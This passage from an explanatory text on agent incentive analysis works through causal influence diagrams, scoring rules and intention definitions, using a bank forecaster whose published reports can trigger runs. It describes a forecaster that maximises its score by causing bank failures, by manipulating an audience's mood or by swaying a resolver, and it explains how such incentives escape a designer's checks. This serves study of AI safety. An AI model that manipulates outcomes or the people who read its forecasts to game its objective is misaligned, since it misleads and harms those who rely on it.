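$$(0.2 + 0.75q)(1-q)^2 + (0.8 - 0.75q)q^2 = 0.2 + 0.35q - 0.5q^2.$$

The coefficient of $q^2$ is negative, so the loss rises and then falls as the report increases, and it is lowest at one end of the range. The loss is 0.2 at a report of 0 and 0.05 at a report of 1. The best report is therefore 1, and the bank then fails with probability 0.95. Randomising between reports cannot lower the loss further, because it only averages their losses.

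The table below separates the loss into the two terms from the opening example, with $p$ as the probability of failure after publication.

| Report $q$ | Failure probability $p$ | Inaccuracy $(q-p)^2$ | Uncertainty $p(1-p)$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.2500 |
| 0.35 | 0.4625 | 0.0127 | 0.2486 | 0.2613 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
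| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |

A report is self-consistent if it equals the true probability of failure once depositors have read it. For this bank, the self-consistent report solves $q = 0.2 + 0.75q$, which gives 0.8. A forecaster that reports 0.8 is perfectly accurate, but its expected loss is more than three times that of the optimal forecaster, which reports 1. Reporting 1 slightly overstates the risk, which adds 0.0025 to the loss for inaccuracy but cuts the loss from uncertainty by 0.1125. The bank's weekly probability of failure is then 0.95, when it would otherwise have been 0.2.

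To check whether failure has an instrumental control incentive, we score the report as 1 but let the bank fail or survive as if depositors had read 0. The bank then fails with probability 0.2, for a loss of 0, and survives with probability 0.8, for a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.8 instead of 0.05. Since reporting 1 is the only optimal policy, failure has such an incentive. The run has one too, with the same expected losses, because the report affects failure only through the run.

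The nested calculation isolates the effect that runs through the bank, so the difference of 0.75 leaves out whatever the forecaster gains by adjusting its report to the new circumstances. The difference is also not what the forecaster would lose by actually reporting 0, because the scorer would then grade the 0 as well, and the expected loss would be 0.2.

The definition also doesn't require the forecaster to choose its report because of its influence over the bank. Everitt and colleagues compare the instrumental control incentive with an account of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and others, which covers only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does. They consider that account more refined but not properly formalised. The distinction makes little difference for this bank, because the forecaster's influence over it changes the optimal report. If the report had no effect on depositors,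 the best report would be 0.2 instead of 1.

If the forecaster seals its report, the report doesn't affect whether the bank fails, so $Y_d = Y$ for every $d$ and the instrumental control incentive on failure disappears. Failure still has value of control, which is 0.16, compared with 0.05 when the report is published. The value is lower with a published report because the forecaster already removes most of the uncertainty by reporting 1.

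### Checking a diagram by computer

To find the variables that admit an instrumental control incentive, one searches forward along the arrows from the decision and backward from the utility nodes, and keeps the variables that both searches reach. Each search follows every arrow at most once, so the check is quick even for a large diagram. To check for value of control, one first tests each observation for requisiteness, removes the nonrequisite links, and then searches backward from the utility nodes.

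Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, present a Python library that runs these checks. The user enters a diagram as a list of arrows, together with lists of the decision and utility nodes, and the library treats all other nodes as chance nodes. The bank example takes a few lines:

```python
bank = pycid.CID(
    [("report", "run"), ("run", "failure"),
     ("failure", "score"), ("report", "score")],
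    decisions=["report"],
    utilities=["score"],
)
pycid.admits_ici_list(bank, "report")
```

By the graphical criterion, the last line should list the report, the run, failure and the score. The report is included because a path may begin at the variable in question, and the score because a path may end there. These two entries are uninformative, since a forecaster obviously chooses its report and tries to raise its score. If we delete the arrow from report to run, only the report and the score remain. `admits_voc_list` produces the equivalent list for value of control.

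In the library's published example, a system recommends posts to a user based on a model of the user's original opinions, and receives a reward for clicks. The posts may change those opinions, and the changed opinions affect what the user clicks on. The original opinions, the model of them, the changed opinions and the clicks all admit value of control. The posts, the changed opinions and the clicks admit an instrumental control incentive. The incentive on the changed opinions is worrying because the system may gain by making them easier to predict. Carey and colleagues connect this case with Stuart Russell's warning that such systems change people in ways that make their clicks more predictable. The bank forecaster also gains by making its outcome more predictable.

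We can apply both criteria to a fuller diagram of the bank, in which the forecaster reads a balance sheet and a photocopy of it. The bank's condition affects the balance sheet and the risk of failure.

| Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive, report published | Instrumental control incentive, report sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's condition | yes | no | no |
| Balance sheet | yes | no | no |
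| Photocopy | no | no | no |
| Run | yes | yes | no |
| Failure | yes | yes | no |
| Score | yes | yes | yes |

Each "yes" means that the diagram admits the property, but a particular model may still lack it if its numbers happen to cancel out. The value-of-control column is the same whether or not anyone reads the report.

PyCID can also store probabilities and find optimal policies, but the version that Fox and colleagues describe checks for instrumental control incentives only on the graph. They list calculating these incentives quantitatively as future work, along with support for structural causal models. The calculation can require such a model because a nested potential response concerns what would have happened with the same random factors, which the conditional probabilities that the library stores do not always determine.

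The result also depends on whether the user has drawn every arrow that represents a causal effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) shows that two diagrams can give identical probabilities under every policy but admit different incentives. Suppose that depositors run exactly when the report exceeds 0.5. Someone who saw only reports, runs and failures could replace the arrow from run to failure with one from report to failure, and the new diagram would fit the data perfectly, because anyone who knows the report also knows whether there was a run. The check would then find no instrumental control incentive on the run. The new diagram would also imply that closing the bank's doors to depositors could not save it.

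## When a possible incentive is an actual one

A missing path rules out an instrumental control incentive in every model with the same graph. A path shows only that at least one model with that graph has the incentive, and the model that describes the bank we care about may not.

Under the Brier score a short calculation settles the matter. Let $f(q)$ be the probability of failure once people have read a report of $q$. Failure costs a forecaster that has reported $q$ an extra $(1-q)^2 - q^2 = 1-2q$ compared with survival. Now let the scorer keep grading $q$ while everyone else reads $d$. The expected loss changes by

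$$(f(d) - f(q))(1-2q).$$

If $q$ is the only optimal report, failure has an instrumental control incentive exactly when this product is nonzero for some $d$. For the original bank, where the best report is 1, setting $d$ to 0 gives the 0.75 found earlier. The product is zero for every $d$ if reports do not affect the bank. It is also zero if the optimal report is 0.5, because the forecaster then loses 0.25 whether or not the bank fails.

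### A forecast that defeats itself

Suppose that a regulator reads the report instead of the depositors, and arranges a rescue with probability $q$. The bank fails with probability 0.1 after a rescue and 0.9 without one, so

$$f(q) = 0.9 - 0.8q.$$

The graph has the same shape as before, with the rescue in place of the run, and it admits an instrumental control incentive on both the rescue and the failure. The expected loss is $0.9 - 2.6q + 2.6q^2$, which is lowest when the report is 0.5. That report is also self-consistent, since the bank then fails with probability 0.5.

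The forecaster reported 0.5, so it scores −0.25 in every case. If the regulator read 0 instead, the probability of failure would rise to 0.9, and if the regulator read 1, the probability would fall to 0.1. Neither change affects the expected score, so this model has no instrumental control incentive on the failure or on the rescue.

The forecaster has slightly more influence here than over the original bank, and it would still do better by 0.25 if it could set the outcome itself. Failure is therefore a descendant of the decision and has value of control, but it has no instrumental control incentive. In a graph, these two properties together guarantee that the diagram admits the incentive, but in a particular model they do not guarantee that the incentive is present.

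The incentive is absent here because the best report is 0.5, not because the forecast is self-defeating. A self-fulfilling forecast with $f(q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$ has the same best report and also lacks the incentive. A self-defeating forecast can still create the incentive. If the rescue were a little less effective, so that $f(q) = 0.9 - 0.7q$, the best report would be about 0.52. The forecaster would then lose about 0.23 if the bank failed and 0.27 if it survived, so the incentive would return.

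### A weak effect

If a run in the depositor example raises the probability of failure only from 0.2 to 0.21, the bank fails with probability $0.2 + 0.01q$ after a report of $q$. The self-consistent report is then about 0.202 and the best report is about 0.199. The two reports differ only if the grid of possible reports is finer than hundredths. The forecaster lowers its report because a calmer public makes the bank's survival slightly more certain.

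The model has an instrumental control incentive on failure. If the scorer graded 0.199 but the depositors read 1, the expected loss would rise by about 0.005, from about 0.161 to 0.166. Even this small difference overstates how much the choice of report affects the expected loss, because no sensible forecaster would consider publishing 1. Reporting 0.199 instead of the self-consistent 0.202 improves the expected score by only about 0.00001.

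The table shows what happens as a run becomes more dangerous. The bank fails with probability 0.2 without a run and $0.2 + b$ after one. The fifth column gives the largest change in expected loss that an alternative report could cause through the bank alone. The last column gives the forecaster's gain from making the best report instead of the self-consistent one.

| $b$ | Self-consistent report | Best report | Failure probability after best report | Largest effect through the bank | Gain from best report |
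|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.202 | 0.199 | 0.202 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.111 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

As $b$ rises to 0.4, the forecaster increasingly understates the risk, until it reports 0 for a bank with a one-in-five chance of failing. It keeps reporting 0 until $b$ reaches 0.6, where reports of 0 and 1 are equally good, although the bank fails with probability 0.2 after a report of 0 and 0.8 after a report of 1. Above 0.6, the best report is 1. A small change in the bank's fragility can therefore turn a forecaster that calms depositors into one that sets off a run, even though the graph stays the same.

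### How far the best report can be from an accurate one

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this distortion for scoring rules in general in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A performative prediction influences the outcome it predicts. Earlier work on scoring rules mostly assumed that predictions have no such influence. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

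Oesterheld and colleagues first show that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any report that gives every outcome a positive probability, there is some relationship between reports and outcomes for which that report is the only self-consistent one and another report scores higher. This is true even if changing the report always changes the outcome's probability by less than the report itself changed.

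They also show that such cases are typical. If the scoring rule is smooth and one draws the relationship at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly inside the range of possible reports is both optimal and self-consistent. An accurate report can be optimal only if its effect on the outcome makes no difference to the score at the margin, which requires the numbers to cancel exactly. The self-defeating bank is one of these exceptions. Under the Brier score, then, a path through the outcome usually means there is an incentive, but it may be as small as in the weak-effect example.

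Their main bound limits the inaccuracy of an optimal report. Let $G(q)$ be the expected score of a report $q$ when $q$ is the true probability. With more than two outcomes, $q$ and $f(q)$ are lists of probabilities, and the bars below measure ordinary Euclidean length. If $f$, $G$ and the gradient of $G$ are differentiable at the optimal report $q$, then

$$\lVert q - f(q)\rVert \le \frac{\lVert Df(q)\rVert\,\lVert g(q)\rVert}{\gamma_q}.$$

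Here $Df(q)$ is the sensitivity of the outcome probabilities to the report, and $g(q)$ is the gradient of $G$, which measures how much the forecaster gains as the outcome probabilities shift. The positive number $\gamma_q$ is a lower bound on the curvature of $G$ at $q$. A more curved $G$ penalizes small inaccuracies more heavily. An optimal report can therefore be very inaccurate only if the forecaster has a lot of influence, or if the rule makes some outcomes much more rewarding than others without penalizing errors enough.

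For the Brier score with two outcomes, we can restate the bound in terms of the probability of failure. If $L$ is the steepest slope of $f$, then

$$|q - f(q)| \le L\,|q - 0.5| \le L/2.$$

If $L$ is less than 1, there is exactly one self-consistent report, and the optimal report is at most $L|q-0.5|/(1-L)$ away from it. In the weak-effect example, this bound and the bound on inaccuracy are both exact. The optimal report has an inaccuracy of 0.00301 and is 0.00304 away from the self-consistent report.

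For the original bank, the bounds are loose. They allow an inaccuracy of up to 0.375, when the actual inaccuracy is 0.05, and a distance of up to 1.5 from the self-consistent report, which rules out nothing. Inaccuracy is also a poor measure of influence, because it is small here even though the effect on the bank is very large.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations under the Brier score to see how large the errors tend to be. With two outcomes and a linear relationship of slope between 0 and 1, their bounds were tight up to a slope of 0.5. They then generated random linear relationships among five outcomes and found the optimal report in 948 of them. On average, the optimal report was 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the self-consistent report. The bounds based only on the strength of influence were much looser here. These are toy relationships, so the averages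 are weak evidence of how badly a real forecaster would mislead its readers.

### Buying accuracy with a different scoring rule

For questions with two possible answers, a different proper scoring rule can make the inaccuracy as small as desired if the report's influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with rules in which the gradient of $G$ grows exponentially. In the original bank example, a rule of this kind with $G(q) = e^{100q}/100$ lowers the best report from 1 to 0.83. The bank then fails with probability 0.8225, so the report is accurate to within 0.01.

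The drawback of this rule is that its stakes vary enormously with the true probability. It penalizes a small forecast error about 22,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 0.6 as when it is 0.5. A system trained on it could be much worse at forecasting some probabilities than others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves a small error bound in this way has stakes that vary exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the bound arbitrarily small if all one knows about the relationship is a limit on its slope.

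The exponential rule also leaves the incentive in place. Under it, failure scores higher than survival for every report, whereas under the Brier score the two are equal at 0.5. Even with the self-defeating bank, the forecaster would therefore acquire an instrumental control incentive on failure. The rule penalises inaccuracy so severely that the forecaster stays close to a self-consistent report, but if there are several such reports, it still prefers some to others. In a bank-run example from the same paper, reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. The exponential rule would favour 0.9, or 0.1 if the designer scored survival instead of failure.

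Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already shown that strictly proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating a yes-or-no outcome. It also proposed a simple class of rules to discourage this in a model that includes audits. Later work also changes the forecaster's setting. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), for example, puts several predictors in a zero-sum competition.

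### Incentive and intention

Even a large incentive may not be why the forecaster chose its report. We need a definition of intention to tell whether the forecaster chose the report for its effect.

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) defines intention by deleting nodes from an influence diagram. The decision-maker intends a smallest set of foreseen outcomes whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy. In one of the paper's trolley problems, someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. Diverting the trolley is still best if we delete the one person's death from the diagram, so the death is a side effect. Deleting what happens to the five removes the reason to divert the trolley, so saving them is intended. In a variant where the side track loops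 back and only a collision with the one person can stop the trolley, the definition counts hitting that person as intended, but not killing them.

This definition is hard to apply to the bank. If we delete the failure node, the Brier score has nothing to compare the report with, and the definition does not specify what the score should be in that case.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, avoid deletion. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action had no impact on whether the outcome occurred. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this idea for structural causal influence models. Suppose that the agent follows policy $\pi$ and could have followed $\hat\pi$. It intentionally causes the value of a variable $Y$ in certain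 states of chance $W$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{Y_{\pi|W}}]$$

and no smaller set of states would do. On the right, the agent follows the alternative policy, but in the states $W$ the variable $Y$ takes the value that it would have had under $\pi$. If guaranteeing those values makes the alternative at least as good, then obtaining them was the reason for choosing $\pi$ over it. (The full definition also covers outcomes that provide a sufficient reason only in combination.)

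For the original bank, compare the optimal report of 1 with a report of 0.95:

1. The report of 1 has an expected loss of 0.05. The report of 0.95 would have an expected loss of about 0.081, because the bank would fail less often, with probability 0.9125.
2. The difference in the bank's fate comes from weeks in which the bank is fragile and the depositors would run at a report of 1 but not at 0.95. These weeks have a total probability of 0.0375.
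3. Guarantee that the bank fails in those weeks anyway. The probability of failure after a report of 0.95 is then also 0.95, and the expected loss is 0.0475, which is better than 0.05.
4. On the grid of hundredths, five of the depositors' possible thresholds lie between 0.95 and 1. Guaranteeing failure for only four of them would leave a loss of about 0.054, so no smaller set is enough.

The forecaster therefore intentionally causes the bank to fail in those weeks. It chooses 1 over 0.95 because the higher report causes more failures. The definition does not count failure as intentional when the bank is doomed, because the bank would have failed whatever the forecaster reported. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's broader definition of intending to bring about an outcome would not make that exception, and Ward and colleagues criticise it for allowing agents to intend outcomes they cannot influence.

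The comparison with the self-consistent report of 0.8 is more awkward. That report has an expected loss of 0.16, which is 0.11 worse than a report of 1. If the bank fared as it does after a report of 1, the loss from reporting 0.8 would fall to 0.07. So 0.09 of the advantage of reporting 1 comes from its effect on the bank, and the other 0.02 comes from its being closer to the resulting probability of 0.95. Because 0.8 is still worse, the condition fails. The definition gives a yes-or-no answer even though the forecaster has two reasons to report 1, and that answer depends on which alternative reports we include.

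An incentive can also exist when a report's effect on the outcome is not a reason for choosing that report. Suppose that a bank is certain to fail unless the forecaster reports exactly 0, in which case a reassured buyer saves it half the time. The best report is 1, which has zero loss. Failure has an instrumental control incentive because the expected loss would rise to 0.5 if the buyer read 0 while the scorer graded 1. But if the bank were guaranteed to fail whatever the forecaster reported, every other report would still be worse than 1. The forecaster reports 1 because the bank will fail, and does not intend to cause the failure.

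A graph alone cannot distinguish these cases, because intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, as Ward and colleagues prove. The two concepts differ only within particular models.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. If the forecaster wrongly thinks that nobody will read its report, it will publish 0.2 and unintentionally raise the risk of failure to 0.35. The instrumental control incentive still exists in a model of the actual bank, because the incentive concerns optimal policies in that model, whatever this forecaster believes.

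Because a system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. If we arranged for the original bank to fail with probability 0.95 regardless of the report, an optimal forecaster would change its report from 1 to 0.95, while a forecaster that had only learned to report 1 for troubled banks would still report 1.

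The test has been tried on the language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help. Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

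## Which diagrams join accurate response to control of the outcome

Readers of a bank forecast want it to change when the bank's condition changes, but they don't want the forecaster to gain by making the bank fail. A well-designed forecaster therefore has a response incentive on the causes of the outcome and no instrumental control incentive on the outcome. A diagram can have one incentive without the other because their graphical criteria require different paths.

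The response criterion, as Carey and colleagues stated it in 2020, requires a directed path from the variable to a requisite observation and another from the report to the score. The second path can be the direct arrow from report to score, whereas an instrumental control incentive requires a directed path from the report through the outcome to the score. A sealed forecast keeps the direct arrow but has no path through the bank, so it has a response incentive and no instrumental control incentive. The original bank forecaster has an instrumental control incentive because it can gain by influencing the bank, but it has no response incentive because it observes nothing.

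When the scorer grades a report against its outcome, there is an arrow from outcome to score, so the second half of the test depends only on whether the report can affect the outcome. A designer could instead remove the arrow from outcome to score, but a balance sheet would then be useless to the forecaster unless the scorer graded against something else that depended on the bank's condition.

A diagram that passes the test rules out the control incentive, but one still needs the numbers to confirm the response incentive.

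Everitt and colleagues look for the same combination in the recommender system described earlier, which should adapt to a user's interests but gain nothing by changing the user's opinions.

### Five structures

In each case below, the forecaster reads a balance sheet that reflects the bank's condition. These examples and their numbers are also invented.

The safest case is prediction of fixed past data. The forecaster reads old balance sheets and estimates whether each bank failed, and the scorer checks the estimates against the records. The bank's condition affected both the balance sheet and the record, so the balance sheet is useful evidence, but no estimate made now can change the record. Ordinary supervised learning has this structure. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* says theorem proving does too, since a computer can check a proposed proof.

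A published forecast that is graded on the event passes the first half of the test but fails the second, because depositors who read the forecast may run on the bank.

In a series of forecasts, an early report can make a later outcome easier to predict. Suppose the forecaster first reports the probability that the bank made a loss last quarter. Depositors read this report and run on the bank during the following month with the reported probability. Whatever happened last quarter, the bank fails with probability 0.95 after a run and 0.2 without one. The forecaster then privately estimates the probability that the bank will fail, and it maximises the sum of its two scores. It has an instrumental control incentive on the failure, through the path first report → run → failure → second score, but not on last quarter's result, which its first report cannot change.

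When the evidence puts the probability of a loss last quarter at 0.3, the forecaster's best first answer depends on whether it will learn if there was a run before it gives its second answer. If it will not learn this, the best first answer understates the probability at 0.17, because a calmer public makes the bank's fate less uncertain. If it will, the best first answer overstates the probability at 0.36, because a bank that has suffered a run is easier to predict than one that has not.

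The fourth structure has a judge who reads the report and decides its score before anyone knows whether the bank will fail. The judge's opinion is then on a path to the score, while the bank's failure has no path to it. For example, a judge might initially put the risk at 0.2, move halfway towards whatever the report says, and penalise the squared distance between the report and the resulting opinion. The best report is then 0.2 whether the bank is sound or weak, since any other report would differ from the judge's resulting opinion. If the report is the judge's only source of information about the bank, the balance sheet is nonrequisite and the diagram admits no response incentive on the bank's condition. If the judge has also seen independent evidence, the balance sheet helps the forecaster predict the judge's opinion, and a response incentive becomes possible.

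*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* describes a more elaborate version called debate, in which two systems argue before a user and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. Each system can expose weaknesses in the other's answer, and the user does not have to wait to see what happens. The paper adds that the winning answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

Finally, a report can affect how someone resolves the question. Suppose the bank fails outright with probability 0.1 and a rival takes it over with probability 0.3, and it is unclear whether a takeover counts as a failure. Depositors never see the report, but the official who resolves the question does. If there is a takeover, the official rules it a failure with probability equal to the report, $q$, so the recorded probability of failure is $0.1 + 0.3q$. The best report is 0, which has an expected loss of 0.1, compared with about 0.12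 for the self-consistent report of about 0.14. Reporting 0 doesn't change what happens to the bank, but it means the official records every takeover as a survival.

| Structure | Response incentive on the bank's condition | Instrumental control incentive on the event in question | Other variables with a control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed past data | yes | no | none |
| Published forecast graded on the event | yes | yes | run |
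| First report in the series | yes | no for last quarter's result, yes for the later failure | run |
| Report graded by a judge | only if the judge has other evidence | no | judge's opinion |
| Report that affects the ruling | yes | no | ruling |

"Yes" means that the diagram admits the incentive. The last column leaves out the report and the score, which always qualify. A designer who looked only at the bank would find no control incentive in the last two structures. The designer must also apply the test to whatever the scorer uses, which may be an opinion or a ruling about the event.

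Carey and colleagues warn that an incentive on one variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive on a second variable would, even if the second has none. A full list of incentives can therefore mislead. Suppose the scorer grades the forecast against the bank's share price on Friday, before any failure. The failure then has no path to the score. But if a run made the price easier to predict, the forecaster could still gain by causing a run, and the bank's failure would be a side effect.

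### When control displaces the evidence

A published forecast admits both incentives, but an incentive to control the outcome can make the forecaster's evidence useless to it. In the earlier example, the sound bank has a baseline risk of 0.1 and the weak bank has one of 0.3. If either bank fails with probability 0.95 after a run, the failure probability after a report of $q$, averaged over the two banks, is $0.2 + 0.75q$, the same as for the original bank.

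For a bank with baseline risk $a$, the failure probability is $a + (0.95 - a)q$, and the expected loss is

$$a + (0.95 - 3a)q + (2a - 0.9)q^2.$$

When $a$ is below 0.45, the coefficient of $q^2$ is negative, so the best report is either 0 or 1. A report of 0 has an expected loss of $a$, and a report of 1 has an expected loss of 0.05, the chance that the bank survives a run. The forecaster should therefore report 0 if the baseline risk $a$ is below 0.05 and 1 if it is above.

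| Baseline risk | Best sealed report | Best published report | Failure probability after publication | Expected loss after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The best report is 1 whether the bank is sound or weak. The balance sheet was worth 0.01 to a sealed forecaster but is now worth nothing. The bank's condition no longer has a response incentive in this model, although the diagram still admits one.

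If the two baseline risks are instead 0.02 and 0.38, the average is still 0.2, but the balance sheet matters again. With it, the forecaster reports 0 for the sound bank and 1 for the weak one, and the expected loss averages 0.035. Without it, the forecaster would report 1 for both, with an expected loss of 0.05. The balance sheet therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.015. The bank's condition has a response incentive, and failure has an instrumental control incentive.

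The forecaster uses the balance sheet only to decide whether to calm the depositors or alarm them, which is not the response that readers wanted. It would give the same report for banks with baseline risks of 0.06 and 0.38, but opposite reports for banks with baseline risks of 0.04 and 0.06. A response incentive requires only that some change to the bank's condition would change the report, even if the report does not track the risk.

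The forecaster's record would not reveal the problem. Banks given a report of 0 fail 2% of the time, and banks given a report of 1 fail 95% of the time, so the reports look accurate. The average loss of 0.035 is also much lower than the 0.128 that a sealed forecaster would get by reporting the exact risks of 0.02 and 0.38.

The model keeps depositors' behaviour fixed, though they might stop listening to a forecaster that raised the alarm about nearly every bank. Carey acknowledges that if others observe an agent's policy and respond strategically, incentives may arise through routes that a single-agent graph does not show. But for this bank, experience would give depositors little reason to stop listening, because the alarm is self-fulfilling. A depositor who ignored a report of 1 while the others ran would be holding money in a bank with a 95% chance of failing.

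### Why the audience becomes worth studying

The forecaster's best report depends on how strongly depositors react to it, so it is useful to know how credulous they are. In a variant of the original bank example, depositors are equally likely to be credulous or indifferent in a given week. If they are credulous, they run with probability $q$, as before, and if they are indifferent, they ignore the report.

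A forecaster that cannot tell whether the week is credulous or indifferent faces an average failure probability of $0.2 + 0.375q$. Its best report is 0.05, with an expected loss of about 0.199. If it can see the depositors' mood, it reports 1 in a credulous week and 0.2 in an indifferent one. The expected losses are then 0.05 and 0.16, which average 0.105. Knowing the mood therefore reduces the expected loss by about 0.094, more than nine times the reduction from seeing the balance sheet for the sealed forecaster with risks of 0.1 and 0.3.

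In the graph, the mood has an arrow into the run, so it is a cause of the bank's failure, as is the bank's condition. If the forecaster has an opinion poll of depositors, the path mood → poll → report satisfies the criterion for a response incentive. The criterion does not distinguish a cause that makes the bank riskier from one that makes the report more powerful. If the forecaster seals its report, the mood no longer matters here, because only a published report can set off a run.

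Attention to the audience doesn't prove manipulation, however, because a forecaster that aimed only to be accurate after publication would also need to know the audience's mood. The self-consistent report is 0.8 in a credulous week and 0.2 in an indifferent one. The score-maximising forecaster uses this information differently, reporting 1 in a credulous week when the accurate forecaster would report 0.8.

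### What a missing arrow does to the verdict

All these verdicts depend on which arrows the diagram includes, so omitting one can make a diagram pass when it should fail. In the earlier example based on *Agent Incentives*, leaving out the arrow from run to failure hid the incentive on the run. The same kind of mistake can hide an incentive on the outcome.

Suppose again that depositors run exactly when the report exceeds 0.5, and that the bank always fails after a run and never fails otherwise. The report then determines the outcome, so anyone can calculate the score from the report alone. An analyst could therefore leave out the arrow from failure to score and still fit every observation. The resulting diagram would have no path from report through failure to score, so it would miss the forecaster's instrumental control incentive on failure. The incentive exists because switching the outcome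 while holding an optimal report of 0 or 1 fixed would raise the loss from 0 to 1. To detect the missing arrow, the analyst would have to intervene, for instance by rescuing the bank after a report of 1 and seeing the score fall from 0 to −1.

Few designers would overlook that arrow, since they wrote the scoring rule. Everitt and colleagues point out that many causal relationships follow directly from how designers build a system and its objective. It is harder to establish whether the report affects the bank, because that depends on who reads it and how they react. A year of trials with sealed reports would give no evidence about depositors' reactions. An analyst relying on those trials would have no reason to draw an arrow from report to run, although publishing the report would create one.

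When checking for an incentive to control the outcome, it is safer to include a doubtful arrow, because leaving out a real one can hide the incentive, while including an unnecessary one can only raise a false alarm. If there is a 1% chance that a sealed report will leak, the analyst should include the arrow from report to run, even though the best report for the original bank is still 0.20 to the nearest hundredth. When checking for the response that readers want, an unnecessary arrow is the more dangerous mistake. An analyst who wrongly believed that the judge had independent evidence about the bank would think that the forecaster might respond to the bank's condition, when it had no reason to.

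The choice of utility node can also remove a path while leaving the behaviour unchanged. In their series on causal foundations, Everitt and colleagues discuss actor-critic systems, in which a critic learns to predict the actual reward and an actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. A critic trained on many weeks of the original bank would predict a score of −0.2 after a report of 0, −0.16 after 0.8 and −0.05 after 1, so a forecaster that maximised the critic's rating would report 1. But if the rating is the utility node, this week's failure is not on a path from the report to the utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it.

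Carey makes a similar point about Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The whole learner, treated as the agent, may have an incentive to control the future state. That incentive disappears if we treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, even though the physical system is the same and its influence may still be "finely-tuned" to its objective. An assessment of the forecaster should therefore also consider where the critic's ratings came from.

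### Several reports

When a predictor makes several reports, an incentive at one can depend on the policy for the others. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock whose code is 9, 9. If the first digit entered is 9, the second digit determines whether the lock opens, so there is an instrumental control incentive on it. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so there is no incentive. Likewise, if depositors run only after two alarming reports in a row, Tuesday's report can affect the bank only if Monday's was alarming.

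Carey therefore defines four versions of each incentive. The incentive may hold for every policy or only for some, and the policies considered may be all possible ones or only the optimal ones. In the lock example, the incentive on the second digit holds under every optimal policy, but not under every policy.

A simple check can still rule out all four versions of the incentive at a given decision. It treats every other decision as a chance node and applies the single-decision criterion to the one that remains. In the series about last quarter's loss and next month's failure, the check rules out any incentive to control the failure at the second report, which nobody reads, but not at the first. A positive result shows only that the incentive exists for some way of specifying the model and some set of choices at the other decisions, and those choices may not be part of any optimal policy.

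More precise results exist for value of information, which bears on the response half of the test. A later decision can make an earlier observation worthless. If the forecaster will see the balance sheet again before its final report, and only the final report affects its score, it can ignore the balance sheet the first time. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* handles such cases by removing nonrequisite information links one at a time, since removing one may make another nonrequisite. An observation of a chance node can be valuable in some model if and only if its link remains at the end. The proof constructs models in which the later decision cannot substitute for the earlier one. The result covers only soluble diagrams, and the paper leaves response incentives and instrumental control incentives to future work.

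It also excludes the value of remembering one's own past decisions. If the forecaster can settle on its first report in advance, it may gain nothing by looking at that report again later, unless it has forgotten the evidence behind it. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which one decision-maker sees the result of a coin toss and a second sees only what the first decided. They receive 1 if the second names the result correctly and 0 otherwise. The first can use its decision to pass on the result, which gives an expected reward of 1. If the second could not see that decision, the best expected reward would be 0.5.

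A forecaster whose only memory between weeks was its published reports could use them in the same way. It might slightly distort this week's number to record what the balance sheet showed, even if no depositor reacted to the number.

For diagrams with this kind of forgetting, a criterion by Lee and Bareinboim can show that some observations are useless, but nobody has established whether it finds every observation that can be ruled out from the graph. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its requirements is necessary for a wide class of graphs and leave open whether the others are. They explain that this matters for control because an agent can intentionally manipulate a variable to obtain an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that variable to the outcome, and the information that reaches each of its later decisions along the path is useful for that decision. If Monday's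 report can affect the bank only by changing Tuesday's report, and the forecaster has no use for Monday's report on Tuesday, then it cannot intentionally manipulate the bank along that path. The simpler check, which treats Tuesday's report as a chance node, would still count the path.

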